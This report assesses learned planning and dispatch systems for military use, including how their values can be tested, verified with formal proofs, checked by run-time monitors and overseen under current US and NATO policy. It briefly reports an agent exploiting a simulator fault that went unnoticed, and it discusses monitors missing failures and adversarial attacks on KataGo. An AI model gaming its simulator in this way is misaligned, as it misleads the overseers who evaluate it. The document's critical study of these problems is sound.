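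### Small problems and large ones

If a problem is small and its probabilities are known, a planner can calculate the best policy without learning or expert judgement. One method, *policy iteration*, starts with any policy, calculates its values, switches to the actions that score best under those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. If the starting policy is "fly to every call", the first pass gives a ready helicopter in the last period a value of 3.6 and changes the first-period decision on routine calls from flying to holding. The second pass changes nothing, so the policy is optimal. In a 2018 study of evacuation dispatch, Jenkins and colleagues found that policy iteration needed far less computation than linear programming.

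Exact solutions also show how far a learned policy falls short of the optimum. *Approximate dynamic programming for missile defense interceptor fire control* (Davis, Robbins and Lunday, 2017) studies a defender who must decide how many interceptors to use now when more attacks may follow. In the most realistic of the four cases, the learned policy fell short by 7.74 per cent on average. The learned policy took a few minutes to compute and the exact one took 12 hours, according to Davis's *Determination of Fire Control Policies via Approximate Dynamic Programming*. The exact method is better for a staff with 12 hours to spare. But each extra type of interceptor or asset multiplies the number of possible situations, and a problem with a hundred times as many situations would take at least 50 days at the same speed.

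When researchers cannot compute the optimal policy, they usually compare learned policies with current practice. In medical evacuation, that often means sending the closest available helicopter, however urgent the call. Rettke, Robbins and Lunday (2016), in *Approximate dynamic programming for the dispatch of military medical evacuation assets*, and Jenkins, Robbins and Lunday (2021), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Military Medical Evacuation Dispatching Policies*, both used such rules as baselines. Wooten also used such a rule in *Examining How Standby Assets Impact Optimal Dispatching Decisions*, but the problem there was small enough to solve exactly too.

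| Study | Scenario | Learned policy against current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rettke and colleagues | Northern Syria | Up to nearly 31% better on a lifesaving measure |
| Jenkins and colleagues, features chosen by people | Southern Azerbaijan | Significantly better in 24 of 30 cases |
| Jenkins and colleagues, neural network | Southern Azerbaijan | Significantly better in 27 of 30 cases |
| Wooten | Iraq | Better in all cases; within 2.62% of the optimum |

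In the main Azerbaijan scenario, the neural network cut the average response time for important urgent calls by 39 minutes. It also beat the version with hand-chosen features in all 30 cases, which is good evidence for letting a program find its own features in this problem.

The evidence against hand-written rules in general is weaker. These baselines represent what units do, so improving on them would matter to those units. But a rule that ignores urgency has an obvious flaw, which a person can fix by having the rule keep a helicopter back for urgent calls. A study would need to compare learning with this improved rule to show how much learning adds.

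Learning also becomes harder as problems grow, as Black and Darken found on their larger wargame boards. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) addresses this problem. If ten interceptors can each go to any of ten incoming missiles, there are ten billion possible assignments. The paper's model uses *attention*, a network component that weighs every item in a list against the others and can accept lists of different lengths. The paper reports that the model outperformed selected exact and heuristic algorithms.

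An exact algorithm that runs to the end finds the best assignment, so the model can't have found a better one. The model can be faster, or it can find a better assignment when the exact algorithm runs out of time. It can also find better assignments than heuristics, which are quick rules of thumb, but how impressive that is depends on which heuristics the researchers chose.

### Short conflicts and long ones

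Summers (2017), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Comparing Firing Solutions*, gives enough detail to show where learning did better and worse than hand-written rules in missile defence. The defender protects two assets against repeated attacks, and performance is measured by expected damage. Summers compared two versions of approximate dynamic programming (ADP) with two hand-written rules. One rule fires a single interceptor at each incoming missile, and the other fires two, which was the US Army's practice at the time.

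The first version of ADP was significantly better than both rules in 8 of 32 cases, and the one-interceptor rule was significantly better than ADP in 6. The table divides these results by the expected length of the conflict and the accuracy of the interceptors, with eight cases in each cell.

| | Less accurate interceptors | More accurate interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Short conflict | Learning 5, rule 0 | Learning 0, rule 0 |
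| Long conflict | Learning 3, rule 0 | Learning 0, rule 6 |

The second version both won and lost in the same six cases. The Army's two-interceptor practice never did significantly better than the first version or the one-interceptor rule.

Summers examined one of the losses more closely and found that the learned policies kept using two interceptors per missile even when stocks were low, which suggests that they undervalued interceptors held in reserve. This mistake does more harm in longer conflicts and when interceptors are accurate, because the second one then adds less. Summers proposed adding a feature that indicates when to switch from two interceptors to one. A person could write the same switch into a rule, which would also be a stronger baseline than either of the fixed ones.

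The wins also need some discounting, because for each case Summers trained 96 policies (32 combinations of training settings with three random seeds each) and reported the best one. Each score is an average over 2,000 simulated conflicts, with a margin of error of about ±0.8 in the short conflicts. If 96 equally good policies had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 1 point too high.

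Summers also published the scores for the other two seeds at the winning settings. In the first version's eight wins, the reported policies beat the better rule by an average of 2.07 points, but the other two seeds beat it by only 0.70. Those seeds averaged better than the rule in six of the eight cases and worse in two. Learning still has an advantage, but a smaller one than the headline results suggest. A staff may reasonably pick the best of 96 policies if it then tests that policy in new simulations.

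### A learned commander against an expert rule engine

Most of these baselines are single rules. Goecks and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, used a fuller baseline in TigerClaw, a scenario in which a brigade attacks across a dry valley. They ran the scenario in OpSim, an Army planning simulator, and used its built-in rule engine as the baseline. Military experts had written the engine from doctrine, so the baseline did not come from the team that trained the learned commander.

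The learned commander trained on 212,000 simulated battles, and the team then tested each commander in 100 more.

| Average per battle | Expert rule engine | Learned commander |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly units lost | About 4 | 0.4 |
| Enemy units lost | 5.4 | 8.4 |

The learned commander did this by fighting only with its strongest units and keeping the vulnerable ones out of the battle. It was not given this plan, which supports the claim that learning can find useful plans without expert knowledge. But the plan is simple enough to write as a rule, and the difference might have shrunk a good deal if the experts had added that rule to the engine and run it again. The experts had also written the engine for general use, while the learned commander had trained on this one mission with a reward that counted losses on both sides.

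All 100 tests used the saved policy with the highest average reward in training. They measure that policy well but don't show how often training would produce one as good.

In a version of TigerClaw built in StarCraft II, the learned commander scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units. Goecks and colleagues conclude that learned commanders can "significantly" outperform human and doctrine-based baselines, but the human comparison used only ten battles by one player, which is too few to support that conclusion.

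They also report that an early agent found a fault in the simulator that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. Faults like this can reverse the result of a comparison. In the evacuation simulator with the faulty landing site, the learned plan scores 7.2, while the expert's rules, with landing sites picked at random, score about 5.57. The rules do better in the field. Goecks and colleagues found that agents' use of such faults often went unnoticed until someone studied the trained policy closely.

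### Fighting a wildfire with two aircraft

*Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) offers a more recent comparison, from outside the armed forces. It trains a program to direct two firefighting aircraft in a simulation based on the Palisades fire of January 2025. Every ten minutes, the program assigns each aircraft one of 24 tactics, such as protecting areas with highly combustible vegetation. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of damage, and it drops by another point if the fire spreads beyond the region.

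Over the last 1,000 of 3,000 training runs, the learned coordinator averaged 0.911, compared with 0.755 for a baseline that picks tactics at random. The medians are closer, at 0.935 and 0.888, so a good part of the advantage probably comes from avoiding the worst outcomes. Çetinkaya and colleagues regard the result as a conservative estimate because longer training would probably improve the coordinator further.

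Beating random choices shows that the program learned something, but not that it learned more than a fire chief already knows. A stronger but still simple baseline would give each aircraft one fixed tactic for the whole mission. Two aircraft with 24 tactics each have 576 combinations, so the 3,000 simulations used for training could have tested every combination five times. The most promising ones would then need more runs to check whether their results were due to luck.

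The score itself is hand-designed, and it gives equal weight to burnt area, cost, emissions and casualties, each as a share of its worst possible total. For casualties, that total is the region's whole population, so in a town of 20,000 people, 12 deaths would lower the score by only 0.00015. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the learned tactics would save more lives.

### Costs and unpublished failures

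Performance scores usually leave out the computing time and setup work each method needs. Training the learned commander in OpSim took 39 parallel workers 44 hours, and some changes to the forces or the mission would require retraining. The learned commander in StarCraft II needed more than 40 million training steps, which took about five days at the team's training speed. Before any training can start, somebody has to connect the simulator to the learning software. Scholl and colleagues describe this as a one-time investment for each simulator, but warn that links to other planning tools need continuous upkeep.

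Hand-designed systems have running costs too. Goecks and colleagues review several US military planning projects from the 1990s and 2000s that produced effective results once people had described the problem precisely. Each new type of equipment or tactic then required long and expensive manual changes. A rule engine that loses narrowly to a learned commander might be cheaper or much more expensive over ten years, and none of these comparisons measures long-term cost.

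Unpublished failures also distort the record. *A review of approximate dynamic programming applications within military operations research* (Rempel and Cai, 2021) could cover only what researchers had released. If twenty teams train a planner, five beat their baseline, and only those five publish, readers will see five wins out of five. *AGAMOTTO* is a useful exception because it reports that its simulated squad mostly failed its mission. Failures of hand-written planning systems can also go unreported, especially when the armed forces that use them classify the results.

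## Can learned values be verified before deployment?

Suppose a contractor delivers a program that values the two-period evacuation mission at 5.52, and a test officer must approve it before dispatchers rely on it. Approval could mean that the rewards of 10 and 2 express what the commander wants, that missions flown on the program's advice will earn 5.52 on average, or that the program will never recommend something unacceptable, such as sending a helicopter to a dangerous site without an escort.

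"Verification" can mean checking that a program's values are accurate, that its advice is good, that commanders would endorse its rewards, or that it never recommends an unacceptable flight. A program can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. If it values a ready helicopter at 4 when the correct value is 3.6, it is inaccurate but can still give good advice. Another program may value every situation accurately under rewards that no commander would endorse. Accurate values also don't rule out unacceptable flights, because recommending one in a thousand missions barely changes a program's average result.

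Verification means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking that the specification and the model behind it fit the real purpose. The commander has to judge whether the reward is right, as part of validation. Engineers can specify safety as a list of things a plan must never do. They can also require the learned values to be accurate, but nobody can supply the correct values to compare them with.

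### Why values have no answer key

Testers cannot check a learned value against labelled examples, as they can a program that recognises vehicles in photographs, because the value predicts outcomes under conditions that have not occurred. Under the best policy, the evacuation mission earns 10 points in 51 per cent of cases, 2 in 21 per cent and none in 28 per cent, for an average of 5.52. No single mission can confirm or contradict that average. Testers would need about 330 missions, flown under the same conditions and policy, to estimate it to within half a point with 95 per cent confidence.

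Running 330 missions in a simulator takes little time. The comparison is worth making because it catches errors that training left in the critic, though it can't catch errors in the simulator. In the field, a unit that flies one mission a day would need eleven months to collect 330 results, and conditions may change before then. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021) describes military problems partly by how long past learning takes to become outdated, and gives the example of knowledge that stays valid for at least two weeks but probably not for more than a month.

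A staff also never sees the outcome of a plan it rejected, so an operation can't test how the critic ranked the plans.

When the probabilities are known, the Bellman equation provides a partial substitute for an answer key. For each state, a tester compares the critic's value with the right-hand side of the equation, calculated from the critic's values for the next states. If the two never differ by more than ε, then

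error in any value ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, gaps of at most 0.1 guarantee only that every learned value is within 10 of its true value, and an urgent call is itself worth 10. The guarantee is tighter for short missions, where the same gaps allow an error of at most 0.2 over two undiscounted periods. Both guarantees require testers to check every state, which is impossible in a large problem. Testers can check a sample of states instead, but that guarantees nothing about the rest.

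### What clean test runs are worth

If a program fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, it takes about 300 failure-free runs to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. If one of the n runs fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n.

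Real tests rarely reach such numbers. The X-62A had made 21 flights by September 2023. That many flights without a failure would put the failure rate of an unchanging system below about 13 per cent. But the X-62A's engineers kept changing its software, so its flights provide even less evidence about any one version. After fixing a failure, engineers also need new tests, because they have adjusted the program to the old ones.

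The bound also covers only the conditions that testers sampled. Black and Darken scored their learned managers over 100,000 games, but each manager played only ten scenarios. The sample size for estimating how often a manager fails in a new scenario is therefore ten, and ten successes would leave room for a failure rate of about 26 per cent. The bound no longer applies when an enemy studies the program and then picks the conditions, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

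Testers can search for failures instead of sampling conditions at random, for instance by training a second program to cause them. They find more failures this way, but they can't use the count to estimate a failure rate because the conditions weren't chosen at random. Both methods also need a definition of failure. Testers can easily count lost helicopters, but to count values that are wrong by more than 1, they would need the correct values, which they don't have.

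### Evaluation from past records

If an armed force has records of past missions, it may be able to estimate how a new policy would have done without flying any more. This is *off-policy evaluation*. Each recorded mission gets a weight, which is the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded actions divided by the probability that the old one would have taken them:

weight = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × …

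Here π is the new policy and b the old one. Suppose that with two periods left, the old dispatcher flew to half of the routine calls, apparently at random, and held on the rest, while the new policy always holds. Records in which the dispatcher held then get a weight of 2, and the others get 0. The weighted average is then correct for the new policy.

The method works well when each mission involves one decision. If a mission involves twenty such decisions, each with a ratio of 2, a matching record has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. Only about one record in a million matches the new policy at every step, so a staff with 10,000 records has a 99 per cent chance of having no match. Dividing by the total of the weights prevents extremely large estimates, but if only one record matches, the estimate is just that mission's reward.

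Analysts can reduce the problem by combining the records with a critic. Suppose the critic values holding at 3.0, but the missions in which the dispatcher held earned 3.6 on average. Those missions make up half of the records and have a weight of 2, so the correction is 0.5 × 2 × (3.6 − 3.0) = 0.6, which raises the estimate to 3.6. This *doubly robust* estimate is right on average if either the critic or the old policy's probabilities are right. It also varies less than weighting alone when the critic is roughly accurate, because the large weights then multiply small errors.

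Weighting can't help if the old dispatcher flew to every routine call, because the records then contain no examples of holding and the formula divides by zero. Military records often have this fault because commanders follow doctrine rather than choosing at random. Commanders also seldom write down how likely they were to choose something else. Failures are also missing from air forces' records, and even correct weights can't supply them.

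### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known proofs about a neural network that represents values concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The system chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, with large penalties for near-collisions and small ones for unnecessary alerts. They then computed the expected total penalty of each advisory in each situation. The model's probabilities were known, so the values did not have to be learned by trial and error.

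The resulting table took up more than two gigabytes, which was too much for the computers on many aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the table using less than three megabytes. A network can match a table closely at the points its trainers check and still produce odd advice between them, so the designers could not rely on tests alone.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied this problem in *Reluplex* (2017) using 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 units, each of which outputs either 0 or a positive number.

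A smaller network shows how a proof can cover inputs that nobody tested. Suppose a critic values a helicopter by its remaining fuel x, between 0 and 2 hours:

v(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) − max(0, x − 1)

Engineers want to prove that the value v never falls below 1 for any amount of fuel x in the range. Over the whole range, the first term lies between 1 and 5, and the second, which is subtracted from it, lies between 0 and 1. These bounds guarantee only that v is at least 0. The engineers then split the range at x = 1. When x is at most 1, the second term is 0, so v is 2x + 1, which is at least 1. When x is greater than 1, v is x + 2, which is at least 3. Together, the two cases prove the claim for the whole range.

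A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of units that are on and off. A solver can succeed only if it rules out most of these combinations without checking each one. Reluplex delays splitting the problem into separate cases for a unit being on or off for as long as it can.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. For nearly all the networks they tried, they proved that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another property directly limited a value. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict", where lower is better, should stay below a fixed limit. The solver proved this for most of the networks and ran out of time on the others. It also found a fault in one network, which could recommend something other than continuing the turn or ending the alert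 when the aircraft were far apart vertically and a weak left turn was already advised.

These proofs cover single pieces of advice. They don't establish that an encounter lasting many steps ends safely, that other aircraft behave as the model assumes, or that the designers set the right penalty for an unnecessary alert. Julian and Kochenderfer later extended the analysis to whole encounters by combining bounds on the network's advice with a model of how the aircraft move, so the resulting proofs hold only to the extent that the aircraft move as modeled.

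The ACAS Xu networks could also be compared with the original table they were trained to approximate. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed using a network only in regions where a solver could prove that it agreed with the table, and using the table everywhere else. A military planner whose critic was trained in a combat simulator has no such table to check against or fall back on.

The tools have improved a good deal since 2017. At the 2025 annual competition for neural-network verification, the leading tools could answer nearly all of the questions about the ACAS Xu networks within minutes. Researchers have also proved properties of image-recognition networks with millions of weights, though usually only for tiny changes to a single picture. A mission planner would want proofs that cover whole ranges of situations. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000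 boxes to check, but doing the same with two coordinates for each of forty units gives 10⁸⁰ boxes.

Some proofs could still help a planning staff. Engineers might try to prove that a ready helicopter in the last period never has a value above 10, the most it can earn, or that extra fuel never lowers a value. A failed proof would expose a clear fault in the critic, but even a successful one would not resolve the difference between 3.6 and 9.

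The military has only begun to adopt these methods. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing AI-enabled systems, recommends using formal methods alongside physical tests and involving testers from the start of development. Senczyszyn's slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (2025), present Army-funded work on checking learned systems for armaments. People still have to divide the system's task into subtasks by hand before the hazard analysis, and the slides list formal verification as future work.

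### What an explanation shows about a value

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) says that the difficulty of understanding or justifying a network's decisions is a significant obstacle to using such systems where safety matters. Explanation tools are meant to reduce this difficulty by showing which inputs a value estimate depends on. The simplest measures how much the estimate changes when one input changes slightly.

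A tool that measures the effect of small input changes can mislead. If a helicopter's value levels off once it has two hours of fuel, a small change at three hours has no effect, so fuel appears irrelevant even though the helicopter would be worth nothing with an empty tank.

*Shapley values* avoid this by adding the inputs one at a time and averaging each input's contribution over every possible order. The helicopter and its escort are worth 10 together at the dangerous site and nothing apart, so the helicopter adds 0 if it is added first and 10 if it is added second. The same is true of the escort, so each gets a credit of 5. The credits correctly sum to 10, but an officer who takes them as the value of each aircraft alone might send only the escort and expect 5 instead of 0.

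A planner can also break a value down by reward. The 5.52 for the evacuation mission consists of 5.10 from urgent calls and 0.42 from routine ones, so an officer who knows that urgent calls have become rare can see that the 5.10 is the part to doubt.

Explanation tools can expose some faults. For example, one would have shown that the number of surviving soldiers had no effect on the values in *AGAMOTTO*. But a network can use the right inputs and still combine them badly, and the tools also have faults. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced similar explanations. A plausible explanation from such a method is little evidence that the network learned anything.

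### Monitors that can overrule the program

Engineers who can't prove that a learned system is safe may be able to add a simpler *run-time monitor*, which checks each output while the system is in use and replaces any that breaks a rule. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System monitors human pilots in this way. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up, compares that path with a map of the terrain, and takes control only when a crash is otherwise imminent, regardless of why the pilot is flying towards the ground.

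A monitor for the dispatcher might block any flight without enough fuel to return and any unescorted flight to a dangerous site. These rules involve only a few yes-or-no conditions, so a reviewer can check every combination. Retraining the critic doesn't change the rules, so approving each new version takes much less work.

Suppose the program recommends an unacceptable flight once in 100 missions, and the monitor misses one such flight in 100. If the errors are independent, one unacceptable flight gets through in 10,000 missions. The errors probably aren't independent, because the designers of the simulator and the monitor may have overlooked the same danger. For example, a hand-written rule protected the Go program KataGo from one attack but not from the next.

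A monitor also needs a safe alternative when it rejects the system's choice. An aircraft can pull up, but a dispatcher who refuses a flight leaves a patient waiting, and a force that halts mid-operation may be in more danger than before. Monitoring therefore suits planning tools best when they draft plans early enough for staff to replace a rejected one.

Monitors can also check the accuracy of values, but only after deployment. In the earlier example, the value learned in simulation was 5.52 per mission, but the average in the field was 2.44 because urgent calls were rarer. After twenty missions, an average near 2.44 would be about three standard errors below the learned value, which would give the staff strong reason to stop using that value. Smaller errors take much longer to detect.

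### Holding hand-written values to the same standard

The dispatcher's three if-then rules cover twelve situations, which combine two periods, three kinds of call (counting "none") and whether the helicopter is ready. A reviewer can check all twelve in a few minutes, but this shows only that the rules are best if the rewards are 10 and 2 and calls arrive at the assumed rates. If the chance of an urgent call is below 0.14, the rule to hold the helicopter is wrong.

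A learned value function for the same problem would also be short enough to check line by line. Readability depends largely on size and form, so a single weight from approximate dynamic programming may be easier to review than a rule engine with thousands of entries. A fault like the one in Wang's danger score is easier to trace in a hand-written formula, but someone still has to look for it.

The models behind hand-written values often lack validation as well. In *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal of RAND complained that the Defense Department relied increasingly on combat models that lacked a sound empirical basis. An optimiser that takes its probabilities of loss from such a model has the same weakness. So does a staff that enters 0.9 for "mission success" in a decision matrix, because there is no known correct value to check that prediction against.

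A fair comparison of a rule engine and a network would require the same number of clean runs from each and equal scrutiny of the simulator behind both. Staffs have used decision matrices for decades without such a test. Defenders of that practice can argue that officers know a matrix is rough and treat it that way, but may trust a network's value too much because it is given to two decimal places.

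### RAND's assessment of 2024

In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) considered the technical and organisational risks of using reinforcement learning for command above the level of individual units in the US armed forces. The Defense Department lacks people with the necessary skills and struggles to keep those it has, because private employers pay more. Larger applications also need more training data, and may need more than the department can provide.

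They also found many published remedies for individual problems but no solution for all the problems a broad military application would probably have at once. They recommend starting with narrow applications and using them to prepare for larger ones.

Bunch and colleagues expect people to accept such systems mainly for processes that people already carry out, because nobody can reasonably evaluate the larger ones. This is awkward for advocates of learning, because the case for learned values is strongest where there are too many combinations for a staff to examine. A narrow application is easier to check, but an optimiser or a few good rules may already do the job. Bunch and colleagues describe their report as a first step, and it identifies risks but does not measure how often they occur.

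### Who approves such systems in late 2026

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. The directive requires rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

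Software that only advises a planning staff may fall outside the directive because it is not a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would require a new definition and might bring some planning software under the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions.

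According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also requires national-security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for security and reliability tests. The update was still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September with no public sign of a new version, though the department may have issued one without announcing it.

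The guidance below the directive includes the Responsible AI toolkit on the Tradewind AI website. The toolkit has questions for project teams about whether they have tested every part of a system, including its sensors, data, model and environment, and whether the parts work together. A team can answer yes to all of them without knowing how accurate the learned values are. The team would have to set its own standard for accuracy, for example that no error may be large enough to change the dispatcher's decision.

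The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) distinguishes developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its contract, from operational testing, which measures whether it accomplishes a mission when representative users work with it in the planned environment. The planned environment for a wartime planner is war, so testers have to substitute exercises and simulators. Federal News Network, covering the same study, reported that the Air Force could not yet test AI nearly as rigorously as it required for other weapons.

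Since then, the department's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has shrunk. It had 94 staff before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cut in May 2025, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He called the functions he was removing redundant and not required by law. The order reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and the number was back up to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which covers an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress.

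The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or ended, so the staff cuts don't account for the whole decline. Remaining staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more programmes, often outside their own fields. The auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case of this.

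Outsiders can also see less of the test results. In August 2026, the office restricted its past public reports to holders of a department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official explained that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. Two members of Congress objected that public reports help ensure critical faults get fixed. Both concerns are reasonable, but researchers outside the department will now find it harder to learn how well any fielded planner performed in tests.

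Responsibility for testing autonomous systems is changing too. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that a joint task force will handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over these tests. Testers who work closely with users may notice practical faults sooner. But an organisation responsible for deploying systems has an incentive to pass them, which is why an independent office exists.

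The department has few specialists in responsible AI. The Vanguard USA's *GAO: Pentagon Responsible AI office filled 3 of 10 jobs* reports on an October 2026 audit which found that seven of the division's ten posts were vacant in February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

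NATO has set out principles but no test procedure. Its 2021 AI strategy asks members to give each system a well-defined use and to test it for that use throughout its life. The 2024 revision calls for a shared network of testing facilities across the alliance. If the use were defined, testers would at least know which conditions to sample. If an army approved the evacuation program for rates of urgent calls between 0.2 and 0.4, a dispatcher who found a lower rate would know the approval no longer applied.
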